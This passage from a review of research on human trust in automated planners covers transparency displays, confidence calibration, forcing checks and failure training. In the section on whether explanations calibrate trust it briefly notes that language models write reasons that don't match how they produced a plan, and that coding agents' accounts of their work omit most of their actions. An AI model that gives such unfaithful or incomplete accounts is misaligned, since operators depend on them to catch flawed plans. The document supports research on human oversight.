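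The information about uncertainty seems more likely to have helped people see which recommendations an intelligence report had undermined than to have made them more suspicious in general. General suspicion should also have led them to reject more good recommendations, but correct acceptances didn't fall.

The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because the planner recommended the worse plan equally often with all three displays. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review that also extends the transparency model, suggests that people may trust a fallible planner more when it shows its uncertainty, because they come to trust its ability to recognise its limits. On that view, higher trust was reasonable. But a questionnaire about trust in the planner's decisions can't distinguish this kind of trust from a belief that the planner's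 recommendations are usually right.

Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, tested a similar planner with a different layout. More transparency again improved performance and trust calibration, and participants did not report a significantly higher workload. However, they took longer to respond, probably because they had more to read. According to the 2018 review, people's trust in the planner's ability to analyse information also rose with transparency, whereas it had not changed significantly in the earlier experiment.

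Accounts of the conditions in this follow-up differ. According to Stowers and colleagues, the three displays showed basic information alone, basic information with reasoning, and basic information with reasoning and uncertainty. In the 2018 review's description, the simplest display already included reasoning, the second added predictions, and the third also added uncertainty. Bhaskara describes the displays in a 2016 report the same way. In that report, correct acceptances were lowest with reasoning alone and highest with uncertainty, but the report gave no significance tests. If all three displays included reasoning, comparing them can show the effect of adding predictions and uncertainty, but not the effect of adding reasoning.

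In that report, the display with the most correct acceptances also got the lowest usability ratings. People may find a display less pleasant to use when it gives them more to think about, even if it helps them decide.

### A detail that undid most of the gain

More information doesn't always help operators. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), people guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. When there might be a hazard ahead, a program called RoboLeader suggested a different route, which they could accept or reject. Over three missions it made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong. Command told them by message whether the hazard was still there. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions from command, but the simulation paused while they chose a route.

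In the first experiment, 60 people in three equal groups each saw one version of RoboLeader's message. The first version only recommended a change of route. The second added the reason, such as dense fog. The third also said how old the report behind the recommendation was, such as one hour.

| | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
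| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Usability, from 8 to 56 | 46.8 | 40.8 | 45.8 |

Showing people the planner's reason for a suggestion cut how often they accepted wrong suggestions by about two-thirds and hardly affected how many right ones they rejected. They could have found the same information elsewhere, because icons on the map marked the hazards and command reported whether they had cleared. The reason probably helped by showing people what to check, since someone who read "dense fog" knew to look for a message about fog.

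Adding the age of the report undid most of this gain. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous, and people who couldn't tell whether an hour-old report was still current may have deferred to RoboLeader. They did not measure how people interpreted the age, so this explanation is a guess.

The extra detail did not confuse everyone. Of the 12 people who judged all 18 suggestions correctly, six had seen the age of the report. The number of wrong acceptances also varied much more among people who saw the age than among those who saw only the reason. Some of those who saw the age may have used it to work out whether a report was still valid. Telling people how to interpret it might have helped the others.

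The group that performed best gave the lowest trust and usability ratings. Its trust ratings were significantly lower than those of the group that also saw the age of the report, but not significantly lower than those of the group that saw no reason. A designer who chose a display by either rating would therefore have picked one that let more errors through.

Wright and colleagues interpret the pattern as better calibrated trust in the group that saw only the reason, but the trust ratings alone don't establish this. On a scale from 0% (lowest possible trust) to 100% (highest), average trust was 65% without a reason, 59% with one and 69% with the age added. RoboLeader was right two-thirds of the time. Taken literally, these ratings put the reason-only group's trust furthest from RoboLeader's reliability, even though that group performed best, and its advantage was only in deciding which suggestions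 to accept.

In a second experiment, the map also showed hazards on the alternative route, and RoboLeader's explanations covered how it had weighed them. This time, access to its reasoning had little effect on complacent behaviour, possibly because people could already compare the routes themselves.

The effect may also depend on the person. According to the 2018 review, people who scored low on a complacency questionnaire made better use of the explanations than high scorers, although the two groups did equally well without them. The explanations seemed to harm high scorers more than they helped anyone. Wright and colleagues tested several personal traits, so a new experiment would need to confirm this result.

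### Displaying a reason and understanding it

People may not understand a planner's reasoning even when it is on the screen. Both reviews describe a study by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) that used a simulated robot carrying supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched its display and answered questions about what it was doing, why, and what would happen next.

Showing people the robot's main reason for an action did not significantly improve their answers about why it acted that way. They understood its reasons better when the display also included the predicted effects on time and resources, perhaps because "saving time" means little without an estimate of how much. Adding information about uncertainty did not significantly improve understanding further.

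Trust followed a similar pattern: it rose when the display included predictions but did not rise further when it included uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which reports two studies based on the model, also found that transparency raised trust only up to a point.

Showing predictions can also do harm. In a 2015 experiment that Bhaskara reviews, people chose routes for a team of soldiers and a robot. They used significantly more fuel when the display showed reasons and predicted consequences than when it showed reasons alone. Battery use did not differ significantly.

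The fullest displays included uncertainty in the IMPACT experiment, the age of a report in the convoy experiment and predicted resource use in the soldiers' task. Because the experiments didn't compare larger and smaller amounts of the same information, they don't show that there is a best amount. Bhaskara concludes that researchers still need to find out which types of information help, and in what circumstances.

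### Higher trust and less checking

NASA has studied transparency in a planner for emergency diversions. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues asked 12 commercial pilots to act as ground operators and divert six aircraft in each of six scenarios. For each aircraft, the planner estimated the risks of landing at runways within 200 nautical miles and recommended a runway.

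The basic display showed the recommended runway and its distance. A second display added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and a third also gave reasons for each phase of the flight. Half of the aircraft were low-risk, with at least an 80% chance of success at the recommended runway. The other half were high-risk, with a 40 to 65% chance, but the planner had found no better option.

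| | Recommendation only | With chance of success | With chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots who followed every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Pilots who followed every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

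Trust rose significantly with transparency and was highest when the display showed reasons. Pilots also checked less with the fuller displays, looking up the weather or the approach chart for 28 to 44% of recommendations, compared with 62 to 65% with the basic display.

Pilots' agreement with the planner's recommendations did not clearly rise with their trust. Sadler and colleagues write in the abstract that agreement rose with transparency, but their test found no significant effect. Pilots already followed most recommendations, which left little room for an increase, and 12 pilots are too few to detect a small one. The safest reading is that the fuller displays raised trust and reduced checking but did not demonstrably change where the pilots sent the aircraft.

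This experiment can't show whether the drop in checking was good or bad, because that depends on what the checks would have caught. The planner always recommended the best option by its own calculation. If that calculation was sound, pilots who checked less saved time without missing any errors. But the same habit might have let them miss a flawed recommendation. A test of this would have to include some recommended diversions that were wrong for a reason the pilots could find.

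Seeing the planner's reasons changed the pilots' checking very little once they had seen the chance of success. With high-risk aircraft, they kept looking for alternatives whatever the display showed. Only two pilots followed every high-risk recommendation when they saw reasons. Explaining the danger may have led some to reject the least bad option, but with so few pilots, the result could be due to chance.

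Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots accepted the planner's estimates of risk but not its claim to have found the best alternative. That makes sense, because the reasons a landing will be difficult don't explain why no other airport is better.

### Two ways to explain a plan

A person may find a plan puzzling because they picture the task differently from the planner. Researchers in automated planning call one response to this model reconciliation. It looks for the smallest set of facts that would make the plan come out best in the person's own picture of the task. If $M$ is that picture, $\pi$ is the plan and $E$ is a set of facts from the planner's model, the method looks for

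$$\text{the smallest } E \text{ such that } \pi \text{ is the best plan in } M + E.$$

Suppose the van driver assumes that the planner allows for the Thursday market. By her reckoning, the proposed round takes 50 minutes and the round D–A–C–B–D takes 41, so the proposal looks like a mistake. The explanation needs to include only the fact that A to B takes 6 minutes. With that change, the proposed round takes 38 minutes and is the best.

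But the method assumes that the planner's model is right, and on Thursdays the model is wrong because it leaves out the market. A driver who thinks the planner has new information about the street will accept the explanation and get stuck in the market. Another driver may realise from the same explanation that the planner has left the market out. The explanation can therefore cause over-reliance or prevent it.

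The 2018 review gives a similar example, in which an operator learns from a planner's explanation that it is following an unimportant constraint, and tells it to ignore that constraint. The review extends the transparency model to include information that people give the planner. Our driver, for instance, needs a way to enter the 18 minutes so that she doesn't have to find the same mistake again next Thursday.

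A contrastive explanation instead answers "Why this plan and not that one?" The proposed round and D–A–C–B–D both include the trips between D and A and between B and C, so the comparison depends only on their other trips.

| Round | Trips that differ | Minutes in the planner's data |
|---|---|---|
| D–A–B–C–D | A–B and C–D | 6 + 15 = 21 |
| D–A–C–B–D | A–C and B–D | 12 + 12 = 24 |

The proposed round is better only if the trip from A to B takes less than 9 minutes. Knowing this, the driver can focus on the one figure that could change her mind. This could save much more effort on a route with 148 stops, because two versions of the route may differ in only a few places.

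If the screen showed only the totals, 38 and 41 minutes, the comparison would mislead her by seeming to confirm that her alternative was slower, although on a Thursday it is nine minutes faster. Comparing predicted turbulence misled some pilots on the San Antonio flight in the same way.

A contrast also needs an alternative, and a driver who doesn't suspect a problem may not ask about one. The IMPACT planner avoided this by always offering a plan B. But showing a second choice will not always reveal a planner's flaws, because both plans may depend on the same wrong assumption.

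### Whether explanations calibrate trust

Explanations don't always affect trust and the detection of bad plans in the same way. In the IMPACT experiment, detection improved and trust rose with the fullest display. In the convoy study, however, the group that detected the most errors had the lowest trust. Trust rose among NASA's pilots, who had no planted errors to detect. In the small 2025 study of plans for a ball-carrying robot, explaining a language model's plans didn't change trust.

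For detection alone, the IMPACT and convoy experiments can be compared directly. Showing reasons raised the share of bad recommendations that people rejected from about 55 to 67% in the IMPACT experiment and from 46 to 81% in the convoy one. Also showing uncertainty raised the IMPACT figure to 81%, but also showing the age of the report lowered the convoy figure to 56%.

The difference may arise because explanations help when people can compare them with something they know from another source. In the convoy experiment, people could compare "dense fog" with the latest message from command. The age of the report helped only those who could work out what it implied. An explanation that merely makes a plan sound sensible gives people nothing to compare, and may make them resist bad advice less often, as examples did in the 2024 experiment on explanation styles.

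Explanations might instead work by keeping people engaged, as Wright and colleagues suggest. If so, any relevant text could help, even if it didn't expose a particular error. People in the convoy experiment did not take significantly longer to decide when they saw a reason, but time is a poor measure of engagement because a good explanation can also make the decision easier.

An experiment could separate the two accounts by giving people flawed plans with equally long, accurate explanations, only some of which mention the faulty assumption. Both kinds of explanation should help people reject the plans if engagement matters most, but only those that mention the assumption should help if people need to see the error. The experiment should also include sound plans, to check that people aren't just rejecting more plans overall.

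In the IMPACT experiment, showing the planner's reasoning helped people recognise good plans as well as bad ones, raising correct acceptances by 11 percentage points. Explanations could also teach operators over time which assumptions a planner tends to get wrong, even if they don't expose the flaw in a particular plan.

All of this depends on the explanation being accurate, as the supporting information always was in the IMPACT experiment. Language models can write fluent reasons that don't match how they arrived at a plan, and coding agents' accounts of their work leave out most of their actions. If the van's planner used 6 minutes for the trip from A to B but its explanation wrongly described that time as allowing for the market, the driver would be less likely to find the flaw than with no explanation.

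## Uncertainty displays, required checks and training

An explanation gives operators something to check, but they may not check it. Other remedies warn operators that a plan may fail, make them think before they accept it, or let them practise on failures beforehand.

### Robots that forecast their own success

If a planner can predict when it will do badly, operators know when to take over. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 online participants, who had to get a simulated robot across a grid. Debris could push the robot off course while it drove itself, and falling into a crater ended the task. They saw only the ground near the robot and the ground it had already explored. Participants could let it drive, drive it by hand or abort.

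To make a forecast, the robot simulated 100 drives through the map and weighed the rewards of its good runs against the losses of its bad ones. The screen showed the result as one of five confidence levels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants got random forecasts instead, and everyone also did some tasks without a forecast.

People failed significantly less often with real forecasts than with none. The effect was fairly small: Conlon and colleagues report a Cramér's V of 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the value calculated from their test statistic is about 0.15. People also aborted more tasks, so some avoided failures may have become aborts instead of successes. They lost five bonus points for a failure and three for an abort. Leaving aside the small penalty for driving by hand, aborting was the better choice only if the chance of failure was above 60%.

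Trust ratings hardly changed when the robot gave real forecasts, and neither its rated reliability nor its rated capability rose significantly. Both ratings were at least a standard deviation higher for a robot that drove well than for one that often moved at random. Conlon and colleagues suggest that people were rating the robot's driving rather than its forecasts. A designer who judged the forecasts by these ratings would have missed most of their benefit.

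People also followed the random forecasts, driving by hand more when the robot reported low confidence for no reason. A brittle planner's forecasts could mislead people in the same way. If the van's planner simulated the Thursday round 100 times with 6 minutes for the trip from A to B, every simulated round would finish in 38 minutes and the planner would report very good confidence. A forecast based on past rounds would do better, because past Thursday rounds took about 50 minutes.

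### When the stated confidence is wrong

People are poor at noticing when an AI system's stated confidence is too high. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and then answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60, 70 or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photos, only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident.

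A second experiment with another 126 people added a warning and feedback. Before practising, people read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. During practice they learned whether each answer was right, and afterwards how accurate the AI had been overall. This time, 74% recognised that the overconfident AI was overconfident.

| AI's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Misuse | Disuse | Trust in the AI's predictions | Gain in accuracy (points) |
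|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 30% | 83% | 4.99 | 6.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 4.42 | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | 28% | 73% | 5.17 | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | 29% | 73% | 5.01 | 12.5 |
| 80% | No | 41% | 73% | 5.22 | 7.2 |
| 80% | Yes | 32% | 80% | 4.42 | 8.0 |

Misuse here means adopting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting right advice, but the percentages can't be the over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined earlier. The group with the well-calibrated AI adopted 57% of its advice overall, which would hardly be possible if they had taken 28% of the wrong advice and 27% of the right advice. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

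With the overconfident AI, the warning and feedback reduced misuse from 41% to 32% but raised disuse from 73% to 80%, and accuracy did not improve significantly. With the underconfident AI, they did not significantly change misuse, disuse or accuracy. In both cases, people came to distrust the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as good as before.

The warning may have been too strong. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, when the real gap was 10. Someone who knew the real gap could have subtracted 10 points from each score and otherwise used the advice as before. Li and colleagues also ran the two experiments separately and did not randomly assign people to get the warning, which weakens the comparison.

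Accuracy rose most with the well-calibrated AI, by about 12 points with or without the extra help. People were right about 65% of the time on their own, so they reached roughly 77% with this AI, better than its own 70%. Li and colleagues conclude that the real solution is to correct the confidence scores. But they counted the AI as well calibrated if its average confidence matched its accuracy. By that definition, a planner that was right 70% of the time and gave every plan 70% confidence would be well calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone find the flawed plans.

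Even a valid confidence score for each case may not help. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, such a score on each trial was not effective, but instructions about simple features of the algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of people and automation.

### Making people think before they accept

Required checks, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, interrupt quick acceptance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the ingredient with the second most carbohydrate, which contained little of it.

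In two ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs delayed the advice:

- People made their own decision first and could change it after seeing the suggestion.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to request it.

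Each participant worked with two designs, chosen at random, and a quarter of the scored questions came with a wrong suggestion.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust in the suggestions, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
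| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Delaying the advice more than tripled the share of people who picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. People given delayed advice still did much worse on those meals than people without AI, and they did no better over all meals than people given immediate advice. The averages imply that they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for people given immediate advice. So the delay prevented some over-reliance but caused some under-reliance. That trade-off is worthwhile when a bad plan could send an aircraft between two storms, but not when it would add only three minutes to a delivery round.

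People who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse on the meals where the AI was wrong. Those with higher trust also followed more of its wrong ingredient choices, but not significantly more of its right ones. Trust may have led them to accept bad advice. But participants gave their ratings after answering the questions, so those who had noticed the errors may have lowered their ratings.

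Buçinca and colleagues also state in their abstract that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The averages support this only weakly. Among the ratings, only complexity differed significantly between delayed and immediate advice. Performance did not differ significantly among the three delays, so the experiment doesn't show which delay to use.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the checks were more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, delayed advice raised these people's share of right ingredients from 8 to 29%, but it raised the other participants' share almost as much, from 9 to 26%. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on complete answers, which also required the best replacement and which few participants gave. These rose from 2 to 11% among people with a high need for cognition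 and from 3 to 6% among the rest.

Required checks have had mixed results since then. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three such checks failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In another study it describes, people relied on wrong answers less when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, but showing the complete solution worked better.

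### Required checks on a written plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied such checks to plans. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI-written plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained one deliberate error: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the work was, completed a check, rated it again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted feedback on a flawed plan as over-reliance if it did not mention the error.

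One group had to choose a step and work out what the AI had assumed. A second group had to identify the most critical step and imagine what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both checks, and a control group just clicked to proceed. For the van, the first check might lead the driver to notice that the planner assumes 6 minutes from A to B every day. The second might lead her to think about a breakdown at C, which is useful for contingency planning but unrelated to the market.

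Over-reliance was significantly lower with the assumptions check than with the what-if check. But neither differed significantly from the control group, so these results don't show that adding a check helps. The control group also had to write feedback and could earn a bonus for doing it well, which may have made them more careful than ordinary users.

A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, seems to contradict the first. The odds of accurate feedback were 55% lower with the assumptions check than with no check. But this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse order of the raw results, and it gives higher accuracy for the flawed plans, although their raw accuracy was lower. One explanation is that the analysis modelled inaccurate feedback by mistake. If so, the 55% reduction would apply to inaccurate feedback, which would be evidence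 that the check works. Until somebody settles this, the study gives the check only tentative support.

Workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants rated the what-if check as more helpful, although the people who used it had the highest rate of over-reliance. Ghosh and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between participants' opinions and their results as Buçinca and colleagues.

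### Help that depends on the operator's trust

A check on every plan also slows operators who are already careful. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead had an AI system change its behaviour when a user's trust was very low or very high. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of symptoms. For each of 30 problems, people answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

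Without any extra help, doctors whose trust was high accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors whose trust was low rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Across the experiments, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations are not comparable with Patton's average of about 0.15, because Srinivasan and Thomason first averaged all the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between people.

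The AI added an explanation supporting its answer when the user's trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In the final experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a small language model that is now outdated. Half of them got help adapted to their level of trust.

| Trust before the question | Result | Ordinary help | Adapted help |
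|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Right answers from the AI rejected | 65% | 44% |
| Above 8 | Wrong answers from the AI accepted | 56% | 42% |
| Below 5 or above 8 | Final answers correct | 58% | 68% |

In earlier experiments with a simulated AI, always showing the same explanations worked less well, and always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse. A ten-second pause before the final answer reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

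The explanations seem to have made people better at choosing which of the AI's answers to accept, rather than just more or less willing to accept them. Supporting explanations helped most when the simulated AI was overconfident and right only 64% of the time, slightly less often than people were on their own. Low trust in that AI was reasonable, and accepting more of its answers indiscriminately would not have helped much. The size of the effect is less certain, because the comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed who had such moments.

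The drawback is that the AI needs an estimate of how much the user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of right and wrong answers, but their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's ratings, and no method was good at detecting very low or very high trust. The AI therefore has to ask users how much they trust it, and an operator has little time to answer.

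Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tested a trust rating that people can update at any point in a mission. Twenty-eight participants supervised four or eight simulated drones that searched for tornado survivors and delivered supplies. The quality of the system's suggested flight paths switched between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Poor paths could lead through smoke or out of the search area. When participants reported high trust, they more often behaved in ways that indicate trust. The rating could therefore trigger extra help, but operators would have to keep updating it when they are busy, which is when they may need help most.

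Operators' trust may also lag behind changes in the automation's reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, trust did not follow these changes even though people got immediate feedback on their performance. An assistant that responds only to low trust could then argue for its plans just when an operator is right to doubt them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's ability, but that requires knowing how good the AI is at the task.

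### Practising with failures

Operators who have seen a planner fail may recognise the next failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey studied this with 24 people who ran a simulated plant. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred and diagnosed it. During training, the alarm failed to sound for some people, while others were only told that failures might occur.

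People who had experienced missed alarms relied less blindly on the aid's alarms and overlooked fewer problems. But they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than people who had not, and were just as likely to act on wrong ones, though with only 24 people in the study a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Accepting a flawed plan resembles acting on a wrong diagnosis, so operators of planners should probably practise on flawed plans as well as missing alerts.

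A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That now looks too sweeping, because instructions about the algorithm helped in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. What people learn in training may matter more than whether they are trained. A driver who learns that routes are sometimes wrong can only become more suspicious in general, but one who learns that the planner uses the same travel times every day can work out that it also won't account for a school run or a football match. To test this, researchers could train people on some of a planner's blind spots and test them on others, including some with a different cause.

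It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was their first or second failure with it. They report that bad experiences had stronger effects than good ones, which is encouraging for failure training. But an operator who then sees hundreds of sound plans may relax again. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers caught a smaller share of the planted commands that came late in a session.

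Training sessions also contain far more failures than real work. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) notes that its trainees evidently expected some failures, which are much rarer on the road. Suppose a dispatcher approves ten plans a day and one in 500 is flawed. She will see a flawed plan once every 50 working days on average, so a test on the day of the training reveals little about how she will perform when one arrives. A better test would come after weeks of sound plans and use a flaw she had not practised on. Employers could also plant a flawed plan in ordinary work from time to time, as long as someone stops it before it goes out.

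Trust ratings are unlikely to show whether the training has worked. According to the same driving study, trust does not fall when people expect failures and encounter them within a short period. An operator may therefore leave a training session more alert to flaws but report the same trust as before.

### From single answers to long plans

Most of these remedies have been tried only on tasks with one short answer, where a check takes seconds. A 30-second wait is tolerable for a picture of a meal, but repeated for every stop on a 148-stop route, it would add 74 minutes in total. Asking operators to decide before they see the planner's answer would mean planning the route by hand.

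*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) is the work closest to route planning. It reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance on easy mazes, but they did on harder ones, because checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer earned more money. These results suggest that telling people to be careful is not enough for long plans, and that checking a plan must also take much less effort than making one.

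Uncertainty displays would need to cover the whole plan. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that the whole plan is right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61.$$

An operator who sees 99% beside every step could easily think the whole plan is safe. Small errors in the scores also add up. If each step has a 99% chance of success but the planner claims 99.5%, it would put the whole plan at 78% instead of 61%. And errors are often not independent. On a Thursday, the 12 minutes lost between A and B make every later delivery late, even though the planner has the right driving times for the rest of the round.

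Directing checks to the steps most likely to be wrong would help. Suppose that a 50-step plan contains half an error on average, that an error wastes 30 minutes, and that a one-minute check of a step finds 60% of the errors there. Checking every step takes 50 minutes and saves 9. If the planner could identify five steps that contain 80% of the errors, checking only those would take 5 minutes and save 7.2. But a brittle planner can't identify errors that its model doesn't cover, so the selection should also draw on records of where past plans went wrong.

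The forecasts and the adaptive help would need further changes. Conlon and colleagues warn that a forecast made at the start can quickly go out of date during a longer or more complex task, so the planner would have to update it as the plan unfolds. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the correct answer at once and adjusted their trust, whereas a dispatcher finds out only hours later how a route went.

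Operators could instead approve a long plan in parts. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people could better verify and steer an AI's data analysis when the system split the work into editable subgoals and assumptions. This would let an operator correct a wrong assumption before later steps depend on it. But each approval interrupts the operator, and frequent prompts to replan did harm in the unmanned-vehicle experiments. An experiment on long plans would therefore have to vary how often people stop to check and place some errors early enough to spoil later steps. It would also have to measure the errors caught, the time spent checking, and the damage to sound plans.
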